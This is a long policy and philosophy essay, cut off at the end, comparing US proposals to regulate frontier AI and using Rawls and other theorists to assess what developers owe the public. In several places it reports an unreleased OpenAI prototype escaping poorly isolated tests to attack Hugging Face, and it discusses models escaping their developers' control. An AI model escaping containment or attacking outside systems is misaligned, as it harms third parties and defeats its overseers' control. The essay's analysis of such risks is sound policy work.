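Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if there were a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington,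 D.C. No other agency could halt the model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

The developer would therefore keep control of nearly all its decisions until a catastrophe was close. For example, if tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, Commerce might still struggle to convince the judge that the risk was imminent unless somebody seemed likely to use the model that way soon.

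Safety advocates were angry that a company known for supporting regulation had proposed this. Shakeel Hashim of the publication Transformer objected that the draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. But in comments that thezvi quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock also praised Anthropic's draft for employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information than the main bill before Congress would.

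Bullock also suggested a legitimate reason to limit the power to block models, which is that a president who disliked a particular company could abuse it. The executive branch can already stop some models without a law written for that purpose. Access to two of Anthropic's models stopped on 12 June because of US export controls, and the company restored it on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

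This is a good argument for involving a judge, but not for waiting until harm is imminent. Congress could require a court order and still let the court block any model with dangerous abilities and poor safeguards. Thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that this was the company's aim, but if so, the draft expressed it badly.

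Cimino also promised to revise the draft's preemption clause, which would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. He wanted to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised draft.

### The FRONTIER Act

Most critics compared Anthropic's draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. It went to two House committees the same day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no later action. Neither committee appears to have approved it by December.

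The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and divides their developers into three tiers. All of them would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours and publish a report with each new model. A *large* developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation.

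The bill would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets each company choose its own standards. The verifier would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, including for internal use, as well as whether the company keeps its promises. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That could be hard to apply, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate either, and a developer that expects its model to cure diseases can justify a great deal of risk.

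The bill also doesn't clearly require a very large developer to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though it would fine the developer for failing to say how it will respond to them. The Under Secretary might be able to add this requirement through regulations.

The government's strongest power is the emergency order, which works in this sequence:

1. The Secretary of Commerce makes a preliminary determination that developing, deploying or internally using a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
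2. A provisional order takes effect when the department serves it on the developer, and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer can ask for a hearing within 10 days. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding based on the facts at the time.

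Commerce could therefore stop a training run before having to defend its decision, whereas under Anthropic's draft it would have to win in court first. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A company could lose 45 days of work after a hearing run by the department that issued the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

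The word "imminent" may also be less restrictive than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. A literal reading covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself isn't near. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen might qualify even if nobody had yet tried to misuse it. A court could read the clause more strictly.

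The bill would also improve incident reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum analysis, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm. One is loss of control of a model, which arguably describes the attack on Hugging Face. But the analysis finds that the government would learn a lot and still act only on large events.

The compute threshold is a more serious weakness. The Under Secretary must consider efficiency improvements when reviewing the threshold, and such improvements are a reason to lower it, but the Under Secretary can only raise it. The bill would probably not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, even though Anthropic would almost certainly count as a very large developer if it has trained at least one larger model.

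The tiers also leave a gap, because a laboratory counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research but sold nothing would avoid the framework, the audit and the duty to register. Anthropic's June framework would cover it, because high research spending alone is enough.

### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined what he thought legislation should contain. His outline would remove many more decisions from developers than his company's October draft would. Cimino had said in October that some of Amodei's ideas on pace were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

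Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative website, gives a detailed list of the five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Developers would assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
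- **Embedded evaluators.** Inspectors with access like an employee's would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do at large banks.
- **A speed limit.** A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing.** An agency would set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and block models that crossed a threshold without meeting them.

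The pacing principle differs most from the October draft, because the government wouldn't have to show that a disaster was near. If a model was too capable for its safeguards, the developer would have to improve the safeguards before continuing. In practice, this would move much of the burden of proof to the developer. It would also control pace without limiting compute, and Amodei prefers it to a compute cap. He names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models, as a suitable agency.

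The speed limit targets *recursive self-improvement*, in which a laboratory uses each model to help build the next. If each generation takes 90 days to build, the laboratory completes about four a year. Requiring a 90-day wait before each new model could help build the next would double the cycle to 180 days and halve the number to two. If automation cut the building time to 10 days, the laboratory could complete 36 generations a year without the wait but fewer than four with it, because each cycle would take 100 days.

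The wait therefore has the greatest effect when development is fastest. Amodei compares it to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. But it limits only how often a model can improve its successor, not how large each improvement is, and older models could keep helping during the wait. An agency would also need to decide when a model was "significantly more capable". If it set the threshold too high, a developer could make many small improvements and never have to wait. Exceptions for safety research, which Amodei probably intends, would need policing because much of that research also improves capability.

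Amodei's outline also differs on state law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes him as saying that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Companies that complied with the bill would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care.

The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. It would replace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315. Its text does not mention state shutdown powers, so the one proposed in California might survive. OpenAI has suggested a similar trade, in which Congress would copy the state laws into federal law and then override them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as "reverse federalism".

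### A ban on superintelligence and a voluntary review

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go furthest. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities, according to Common Dreams, and would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations were in place. The bill has not become law, and Casar was still campaigning for it on 30 November.

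The pause would take the decision to begin training away from developers. It could last a long time, because Congress would have to agree on comprehensive rules before it ended. The permanent ban would be hard to apply, because a developer can count FLOP in advance but can't know for certain before training whether a model will surpass human abilities. Current models already do so in some fields and not others. The ban's effectiveness would depend on who decided whether a model had surpassed human abilities, and on what evidence they used.

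President Trump's executive order of early June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call. The director of the National Security Agency reportedly decides which models are covered. If so, officials could include an efficient model that falls below every American compute threshold. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act would cover such a model. Developers would still decide whether to accept a review and whether to release a model after a bad one.

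*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the administration's move towards evaluation before release as a reversal. Of the five measures, only the order appears to be in force.

### One model under each proposal

Suppose a company that has $10 billion in annual revenue and several larger models trains a new model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Staff use it internally for three months before the company releases it. During the second month, testers find that it gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. They don't know of anyone who plans to misuse it.

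| Proposal | Before training | Three months of internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | No power | No power | Voluntary review, if the model counts |
| Anthropic's draft | Probably no power | A judge could stop use if the risk was imminent | A judge could stop release if the risk was imminent |
| FRONTIER Act | No power | No power | No power |
| Amodei's outline | An agency could block training | An agency could block use, and the model could not help build its successor for 60 to 90 days | An agency could block release |
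| Sanders–Casar bill | The pause might forbid the run | The pause or ban might apply | The pause or ban might apply |

The FRONTIER Act grants strong powers, but they would not apply to this model, whatever the company's size, because the model used half the compute needed to count as a frontier model. The company's verifier would still visit but would have no duty to assess the model, and the company would not have to publish a report at release. If the model had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the Secretary could have suspended its training, internal use or release by emergency order.

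The bill can cover smaller models in one way. An emergency order also applies to any model that the developer later trains in substantial part on the outputs of a model named in the order. The company's new model would be covered if the company had distilled it from a larger model already under an order. This is a sensible way to stop a company from evading an order, but it has no effect until the government has acted against the larger model.

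Anthropic's draft would cover the model, assuming it keeps the June framework's threshold, but the government probably couldn't stop the model while the company was using it internally. The Commerce Department would have a somewhat stronger case at release, when millions of people outside the company could ask for the same help, but it would still have to persuade a judge that mass harm was imminent.

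Under Amodei's outline, the company would have assessed the model before training, and the pathogen result would give an agency grounds to stop internal use until the safeguards improved. If the agency let work continue and the wait began when training ended, the company could use the model to help build its successor during the third month under a 60-day wait, but not until about the day of release under a 90-day wait.

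### Whether the rules would protect Anthropic from competition

Hot Air argues that Amodei wants rules that would slow his competitors and that his allies would enforce. Few people outside the leading companies know how to audit a frontier model, and many who do have worked with Anthropic or share its concerns. The commentary goes too far when it treats all outside auditors as effectively controlled by Anthropic. METR, for instance, has publicly criticised one of the company's risk reports. But a law requiring audits would give this small group money and influence.

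The October draft did little about this, since evaluators needed only to register. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would need a licence, would have to disclose their sources of funding, and could lose the licence if they stopped being independent of the industry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent. Amodei's outline would also let embedded evaluators come directly from the government, which would avoid the problem if the government could hire enough of them.

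A critic quoted by Hot Air objects that Anthropic's draft framework would burden much smaller companies because it sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while today's frontier models use about 10^27. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP weakens this argument. The framework's revenue and spending tests would also exempt start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, similarly argues for tying coverage to research spending in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

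Regulation could also serve the companies by making risky work look safe. Alek Westover and Sheffield warn in an essay for the AI Futures Project, a research group, that companies might continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams reports. This worry applies to any of the proposals that rely on outside evaluators, especially if the evaluators can't stop the work.

### Whether they would help China catch up

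Rules that bind only American developers could let Chinese ones overtake them. Hot Air reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that Chinese laboratories released new flagship weights nearly every month in 2026. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules, according to the Greek publication Infocom.

Amodei proposes slowing China as well. The National reports that he wants Congress to pass three bills to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and block remote access from China to data centres. He thinks this would protect the American lead and give companies time to be careful.

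This is only a partial answer, because export controls could slow Chinese training but can't recall weights that Chinese companies have already published. If the lead is as small as one index suggests, a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a meaningful part of it. But the speed limit would let a company sell its new model during the wait and would restrict only the model's use in building better ones, so the company would lose far fewer sales than if the release were delayed for the same length of time.

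### Whether they are strict enough

Other critics think even Amodei's outline would leave too much to developers. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, said the waiting periods were "too fast" and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The calculation above partly supports him. If each model takes 90 days to build, a 60-day wait would still allow more than two generations a year, and each could be much more capable than the last.

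Westover and Sheffield raise a more fundamental objection, arguing that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become. That uncertainty is a particular problem for the pacing principle, which depends on an agency measuring capabilities and matching them to safeguards. One response would be to bar developers from proceeding unless they can show their models are safe. Amodei's outline would allow this but doesn't clearly require it.

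Companies can also easily write risk assessments for show. thezvi doubts that a legal requirement could stop a company determined to game it, and points out that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for SB 53 and keeps another as its real policy.

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the public would lose its benefits. He also believes that companies can build advanced AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. His concern about authoritarian states is a reason against a pause in one country, but not against a pause that included China. thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he supports an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined.

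Bullock agreed with many of the November proposals but criticized Anthropic's conduct, noting that the only federal bill it had supported was its own October draft, which contained almost none of those proposals. He suggested an easy test in which somebody writes the strong bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

Congress has little time left to pass pending bills, which will expire when its current term ends in early January. Democrats, who have mostly resisted overriding state AI laws, will then take control. In September, Semafor reported that the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, so it might not cover an agent that escapes a test or a model that helps build its successor.

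## Whether a fair framework leaves developers free to act as they choose

While Congress debates how much control to take over frontier models, developers still make most of the decisions about building and releasing them. A developer could defend this by saying that the public sets the rules and companies may do as they like within them. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) gave the best-known argument for something close to this view. But he was writing about wealth and opportunity, and his argument supports less freedom for the makers of a dangerous technology than it first seems to.

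### Rawls's division of labour

Rawls (1978) argues in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that principles of justice apply first to a society's *basic structure*, the single system formed by its main institutions, which assigns rights and duties and divides the advantages of cooperation. These institutions include the constitution, property law, the family and the organisation of the economy.

He developed the argument against a simpler view, which he found in John Locke and in his Harvard colleague Robert Nozick. Suppose everyone starts with possessions they hold justly, and property then changes hands only through free and fair agreements. On the simpler view, the result is just, however unequal it becomes. Rawls objects that agreements are fair only under certain conditions, and that a long series of fair agreements can destroy those conditions. His argument has six steps:

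1. People can make free and fair agreements only under fair background conditions. For example, nobody can be so poor that they must accept whatever a rich employer offers.
2. Many agreements that are each fair can together destroy these conditions, for instance by concentrating wealth in a few families.
3. The people making the agreements can't foresee the combined result, and no rule simple enough for them to follow in their own dealings would prevent it.
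4. Institutions can prevent it with general rules, such as inheritance taxes and public education.
5. A just society therefore needs one set of rules to maintain the background conditions and another for individual dealings, such as the law against fraud.
6. When both sets are in force, individuals and associations may pursue their own ends within them, without checking how each decision affects the justice of society as a whole.

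Rawls calls the fair conditions *background justice*. He compares the rules that maintain it to the draft in professional basketball, where the champions choose new players last. The champions did nothing wrong by winning, but without the draft a few teams could become so strong that the games would no longer be worth playing.

Political philosophers call this arrangement the *division of moral labour*. Institutions look after overall justice, and everyone else can get on with their lives. Halliday (2013) identifies the idea's most famous statement as Rawls's remark that principles for institutions "must not be confused with the principles which apply to individuals".

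A developer deciding whether to release a model could adapt the argument. The developer can't know what its competitors will release or how all their models together will affect society, but a regulator can find out and set general rules. If the regulator has done so, the developer only has to check whether its own release follows those rules.

Rawls's argument supports structural rules as much as it supports the developer's freedom. He allows people to ignore the overall effect of their choices because they can rely on other parts of society to correct it. If nobody corrects it, the developer may not ignore it either. A company that uses this argument therefore has to accept that rules on individual releases are not enough.

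### Twenty releases with a 1 percent risk each

Suppose a regulator permits any release with at most a 1 percent chance of serious harm, and in one year 20 developers each release a model that just meets this limit. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model causes serious harm is:

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

Every developer has followed the rule, and each model is 99 percent likely to do no serious harm, but the public still faces a risk of about 18 percent that at least one of them will. The table shows how this risk grows with the number of releases, and how strict the limit on each release would have to be to keep the total risk at 1 percent.

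| Number of releases | Chance of at least one serious harm at 1% each | Limit per release that keeps the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.20% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.05% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 0.01% |

No developer can solve this problem alone. If one of the 20 cancels its release, the total risk falls only from 18.2 to 17.4 percent. That developer gives up all its income from the model, and the risk to the public is still far above the 1 percent level. The developer might not know that 19 others are planning releases.

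A regulator that wants to keep the total risk at 1 percent has to set a rule that accounts for all the releases. It could lower the limit for each model as the number grows, cap the number of releases, or let companies bid for shares of a fixed amount of risk. These are structural rules, and nobody could work out the right limit by examining a single model. They also raise questions of fairness among companies. If the regulator approved releases in order of arrival, for example, the first model could use up the entire 1 percent and leave none for other companies.

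The 18 percent figure assumes the risks are independent. If all 20 models had the same flaw, so that either all caused harm or none did, the chance of any harm would be 1 percent, but all 20 would fail at once. If no two models could fail together, the chance would be 20 percent. The chance for real models is probably somewhere in between, because developers use similar data and training methods.

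Real regulators also can't measure risk precisely enough to tell 0.05 percent from 1 percent. So a rule on total risk would have to apply to things officials can check, such as how securely companies run their tests or how often they release more capable models.

Current rules mostly deal with one company or one model at a time. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the FRONTIER Act appears to require anyone to add up the risks from different companies.

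Medicine has a similar weakness. *A Justice-Led Approach to AI Innovation* (2024), by the philosopher Alex John London in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a dozen clinical trials that each have a reasonable balance of risks and benefits but together may expose patients to risks that the researchers could have avoided by coordinating. London attributes these "portfolio-level" problems partly to ethics boards reviewing one study at a time.

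### Whether lawsuits could limit the total

It is doubtful that developers would take enough care without a rule on the total, even if they expected to pay for the harm they cause. *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law* (Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana, 2022) explains why. Under the traditional law of torts, which covers most civil claims for injury, defendants are liable only for harm they have caused, and taking an unjustified risk is not enough by itself. In the example above, there is an 82 percent chance that nothing happens and none of the 20 developers pays anything.

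The prospect of a large payment could still deter developers, but a catastrophe might cost more than a company owns, and then its owners would not bear the full cost. Victims might also be unable to prove which model an attacker had used.

Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana point to areas where the law doesn't require proof that a particular defendant caused harm. The police can fine a driver for speeding even if nobody is hurt. Courts sometimes use market-share liability, in which the makers of a faulty product pay according to their share of sales, even though a victim can't show whose product did the damage. Legislators could adapt either approach to AI. For example, failing to contain a dangerous test properly could be an offence even if the model didn't escape.

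In a 2014 lecture, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler rejected the view, once held by many scholars, that Rawls's principles cover only constitutional rights, taxes and welfare, and leave contracts and torts to be governed by other values. Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana agree with him. If they are right, liability law is part of the basic structure, and a society can't call its framework complete while that law leaves a serious risk uncontrolled. A developer that relies on the framework is then relying on the courts as well as the regulator.

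### Income and harm

Rawls's division of labour concerns *distributive shares*, meaning how much income, wealth and opportunity people have. His best-known principle on this subject, the *difference principle*, allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible. Hodgson (2012) explains in *Why the Basic Structure?* that the principle does not apply directly to people's own choices. People meet the demands of justice by obeying the rules of the basic structure and doing what is necessary to sustain it.

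The division is most convincing in a case like a new translation model. Suppose the model does most commercial translation at a hundredth of the usual price, and thousands of translators lose their income. London notes that people widely regard help for displaced workers as a job for government and civil society, not as the innovator's sole responsibility. The developer can't tax the businesses that now pay less for translation or run a national retraining programme. If the state does these things well, the developer may release the model without working out what will happen to every translator.

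Suppose tests show that another model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, and no law forbids releasing the model. The victims could lose their lives rather than part of their income, and no tax or welfare payment could correct that afterwards.

Rawls never meant the division to cover such a case. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) sets out *natural duties* that people owe one another whatever their institutions require, so people who follow the rules still have them. They include duties not to injure others or cause unnecessary suffering, and to help people in serious need when the risk or loss to themselves is not too great.

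Rawls adds a natural duty of justice. It requires people to support and comply with just institutions that already exist and apply to them, and to help establish just arrangements that are missing, at least when this doesn't burden them too much. A developer with billions in revenue can bear a considerable burden. At a minimum, it could tell legislators honestly about dangers that only its own staff have seen.

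The duty not to injure can't forbid every risk, or nobody could drive a car. It requires reasonable care, and the law helps settle how much care is reasonable. A driver who keeps to a sensible speed limit has usually taken enough care, but must still brake if a child runs into the road. Likewise, a developer that meets a well-informed safety standard has strong evidence that it took enough care, unless its own tests reveal a danger the standard doesn't cover.

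### What companies may do where the law is silent

A society can be fair overall and still have no rule on a particular danger. It may have honest elections, good schools and a progressive tax system, but no rule on how an AI company must contain agents during a hacking test. New technology makes such gaps likely, because legislators can hardly regulate a practice they have never heard of.

Legislators sometimes leave a gap on purpose. California removed the independent audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, so a company can reasonably conclude that the state does not require it to hire an auditor, but not that the state has approved whatever an auditor might have found.

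The economist Milton Friedman thought companies should have more freedom. In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits*, a 1970 essay in *The New York Times Magazine*, he argued that a business should pursue profit so long as it "stays within the rules of the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud. He thought that an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees, and deciding how to use the proceeds without having been elected. One of his examples was an executive who reduces pollution by more than the law requires or the company's interests justify.

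Friedman's objection is strong when a company uses its money or its product to pursue its managers' politics, but much weaker when the company declines to put strangers in danger. Shareholders are not entitled to profits that come from imposing an unreasonable risk on other people, so an executive who gives up those profits hasn't taxed the shareholders. Even Friedman expected executives to respect both the law and the basic rules embodied in "ethical custom".

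Friedman's view also depends on someone keeping the rules up to date. Elsewhere he accepted that harm to third parties can justify government action. A company that leaves this harm to the government relies on the government to act, and in frontier AI the government often hasn't.

Joseph Heath, a Canadian philosopher, starts from a similar defence of markets but reaches a different conclusion. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society lets companies compete for profit because competition usually makes the economy more efficient. This works only under certain conditions, such as that companies pay the costs they impose on others and customers know what they are buying. When these conditions fail, a company can make money without benefiting anyone else.

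Regulation can correct some of these market failures, but many remain because laws are slow and expensive to enforce and officials often know less than the companies. Heath argues that companies should not exploit the remaining failures, because the reason for letting them seek profit no longer applies where markets fail. A company that does so is like an athlete who ignores the point of the competition by taking a new performance-enhancing drug before officials have banned it.

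The attack on Hugging Face fits this reasoning well. A developer saves time and money by testing hacking agents in a poorly isolated environment, and an outside company bears part of the cost if the agents escape. This is a market failure, and on Heath's view the developer has a duty to avoid it whether or not SB 53 covers the incident.

Competition makes the duty harder to carry out. A careful developer may lose customers to a careless one, and in the earlier example its caution would reduce the public's risk by less than one percentage point. This can excuse a company from some costly precautions. If three equally dangerous models are already available, withholding a fourth may protect almost nobody. The excuse does not apply to the first company to develop a dangerous ability, because its release gives attackers an ability they did not have before. It also does not apply to badly contained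 tests, since a competitor's careless test does not make another company's test safer.

### Cohen and Murphy against separate principles

Some of Rawls's critics reject the division of labour even for income and wealth. Farrelly (2005), in *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice*, uses *dualism* for the view that designing institutions and choosing how to act require fundamentally different principles. G. A. Cohen and Liam Murphy are *monists*, who think the same basic principles apply to both.

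In *Where the Action Is* (1997), the Oxford philosopher Cohen argues that a just society needs an *ethos*, a shared sense of justice that guides people's everyday choices, as well as just laws. Under the difference principle, a talented surgeon may earn far more than others if the high pay is necessary to make her work harder and this benefits the worst-off. Cohen replies that the high pay is usually necessary because she would refuse to work as hard for less. If she truly accepted the difference principle, he argues, she would not insist on the extra money.

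He also asks why the basic structure should be special. If the reason is that it deeply affects people's lives, many personal choices and social attitudes should count too. If the reason is that the law coerces people, it is hard to explain why Rawls includes the family, which mostly works without legal force.

A developer makes the same kind of demand as the surgeon if it threatens to cancel a valuable medical model unless the government drops a costly safety test. The government might have to agree for the sake of patients, but the company itself created that necessity, so Cohen would say that it can't use its threat to justify the weaker rule morally. The objection has less force when the pressure comes from outside the company, such as from a foreign competitor whose decisions it can't control.

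Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, accepts that a division of labour is useful in practice, since it is easier for everyone if a tax office redistributes income than if each person works out what they owe. But Murphy treats this as a convenience, and institutions as only one means of achieving what justice requires. If people have a duty to support good institutions because of what those institutions achieve, it is hard to see why they would have no duty to pursue the same goals directly when the institutions are missing.

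Applied to AI, Murphy's argument implies that lobbying for a better law is not enough. A company that campaigned for mandatory containment while running uncontained tests would be acting absurdly, since it could give people most of the protection immediately by isolating its own tests. The argument is less decisive where a company can achieve little alone. One developer that gave away its profits, for example, would not create a fair tax system.

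*Institutions and Social Justice* defends separate principles against both critics. Hodgson argues that the basic structure controls people's lives in a way that individual greed usually doesn't. People are born under its rules and can't avoid them, whatever they want to do with their lives. In a society with just institutions, a surgeon who demands high pay doesn't control anyone else's life in this way.

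Hodgson's defence is weaker if the institutions are unjust. He accepts that greedy attitudes are then more likely to gain this kind of control, because people at the bottom are more vulnerable. He also thinks a multinational company's effect on the world's poorest people can be a primary concern of justice even if its effect on French citizens is not. A developer therefore has a weaker claim to ignore the wider effects of its choices where public institutions protect people poorly.

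Scheffler, who replied to Cohen in *Is the Basic Structure Basic?* (2006), offers another reason for the division. On his view, the values that suit public institutions differ from those that suit friendships, families and personal projects. A parent may spend an evening with her own child without first asking whether another child needs her more. If institutions take care of justice, people have room for both kinds of value.

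This is a strong defence of a person's freedom but a much weaker one of a corporation's. An AI company has no personal relationships to protect, and its employees can still have full private lives if it must run another month of safety tests. Rawls also does not treat the freedom to run a large company as a basic liberty. As Blankfein-Tabachnick and Kordana point out, his first principle protects personal property but does not settle the wider rules of ownership and markets. Legislators can therefore restrict a model's release for reasons that would not justify restricting someone's religion or choice of career.

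The dispute between dualists and monists matters most for questions such as how much a company charges, where it offers its services and what it does with its profits. The two sides have little reason to disagree about whether a company may expose strangers to serious danger, because on either view the duty not to injure people applies directly to companies.

### When a company helps to write the rules

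Friedman described government as a rule-maker and umpire, which makes companies the players. Rawls's division also works best if the people who write the rules don't profit from them. AI developers often do both. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill, OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53, and Chinese companies helped draft the tests that their own chatbots must pass.

Legislators have good reason to listen to AI developers, since few other people understand how frontier models work. But a company that helped create a loophole is partly responsible for what the law allows, so it can't defend its conduct just by pointing out that it is legal. A start-up that had no influence on the same law is more justified in relying on it.

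Rawls wanted political liberties to have *fair value*, meaning that citizens with similar ability and motivation should have roughly equal chances to influence politics, whatever their wealth. One purpose of background justice is to stop private fortunes from undermining this equality. If a few AI companies become rich enough to shape the laws meant to restrain them, their individually legal business decisions will have damaged the framework that made those decisions acceptable.

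Heath's principles for companies include a duty not to oppose regulation that would correct market failures. A company doesn't have to support every safety bill, and it can point out that a rule would be useless or needlessly expensive. But it should not fight a sound rule to protect a profitable way of shifting risk onto other people.

Rawls asks people to imagine choosing principles of justice from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will have in society. A company could apply the same test to a clause it proposes, asking whether it would still support the clause if it didn't know whether it would be a leading developer, a small competitor or a hospital whose records an escaped agent might steal. If only the leading developer would choose the clause, it is probably a bad one.

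### Whether AI belongs to the basic structure

The discussion so far has treated the developer as an association acting within the basic structure. Gabriel (2022), in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some AI systems are now part of that structure. He is a philosopher at Google DeepMind, so his argument would place demands on his own employer.

Gabriel argues that AI systems increasingly affect background justice, because they are used to help decide who gets credit, insurance and public services. He adds that they have profound effects on people's lives, for example when an algorithm recommends whether a prisoner should get parole. A biased system used across a whole institution can deepen inequalities that a just society would try to reduce.

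If he is right, private goals are not enough to justify using AI in these settings. A bank could not defend an opaque scoring system only by saying that it increased profits. Developers and deployers would have to test such systems beforehand and explain their performance in ordinary language, so that citizens could judge them. The difference principle would also require designers to ask whether a system does as much for the worst-off as any other possible design would, which is a much higher standard than avoiding discrimination.

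Gabriel is less certain about systems outside these institutions, such as recommendation algorithms. But he argues that they must at least be compatible with justice, and that groups creating new technology plausibly have "duties of deployment" to support just institutions and avoid subverting them. He also takes up the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that the public should have a say in any technology with a large enough impact. Critics could object that this leaves too little room for private experiments. Gabriel replies that freedom sometimes needs regulation, because a powerful technology can interfere with people's freedom.

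His main examples overlap heavily with the EU's list of high-risk uses, and most are cases for deployment-level rules. They apply less directly to a general-purpose model. A model that can write poems and assess loans becomes part of the credit system only when a bank decides to use it, and the bank then shares responsibility. But if most banks used the same two or three models, a flaw in one would be a flaw in the country's credit system that no single bank could correct. The developer's choices about training data would then be hard to separate from the basic structure.

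OpenAI's unreleased prototype did not determine anyone's access to credit or welfare when it attacked Hugging Face, so it was not part of the basic structure in Gabriel's sense. The objection to letting it escape comes from the ordinary duty not to harm others.

Lechterman's *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* sets out the traditional view that Gabriel challenges. On this view, principles of justice apply to the background rules of society, and they apply to technology only indirectly, when major institutions use or regulate it, so AI companies don't have to promote equality or seek democratic approval for their models. If they try to, they may be illegitimately privatising a public responsibility. Lechterman also gives the opposing reply that, without a broader idea of the basic structure, it is hard to see how society could meet the demands for justice and accountability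 that AI creates. He thinks the traditional division of labour needs at least "a major upgrade".

The objection about privatisation is serious for some decisions. A company that chooses which political opinions its chatbot will defend could influence hundreds of millions of people who never voted for it. Good intentions don't give it the authority to make that choice. But the objection doesn't apply to a company that isolates its tests or protects its model from theft, because nobody needs a democratic mandate to avoid endangering other people.

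If a developer limits a powerful hacking model to trusted users, it has to decide which hospitals, companies and governments can use it to find their own security weaknesses. Refusing general release may be right, but who gets protection first is partly a public decision. The developer could reasonably make that decision in an emergency, and should hand it over when a legitimate authority is ready.

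### When developers may rely on the framework

The freedom that Rawls describes is real, and a developer can claim it for a particular decision under four conditions:

- **Institutions can correct the effects.** Taxes and retraining can compensate translators for lost income. Nothing can compensate people whom a pathogen has killed.
- **Enforced rules limit the combined effects of all developers' decisions.** A limit on each model is not enough if the number of models can grow without anyone adjusting it.
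- **Lawmakers knew about the risk.** If only the developer knows what its model can do, the absence of a rule does not show that anyone considered the danger acceptable.
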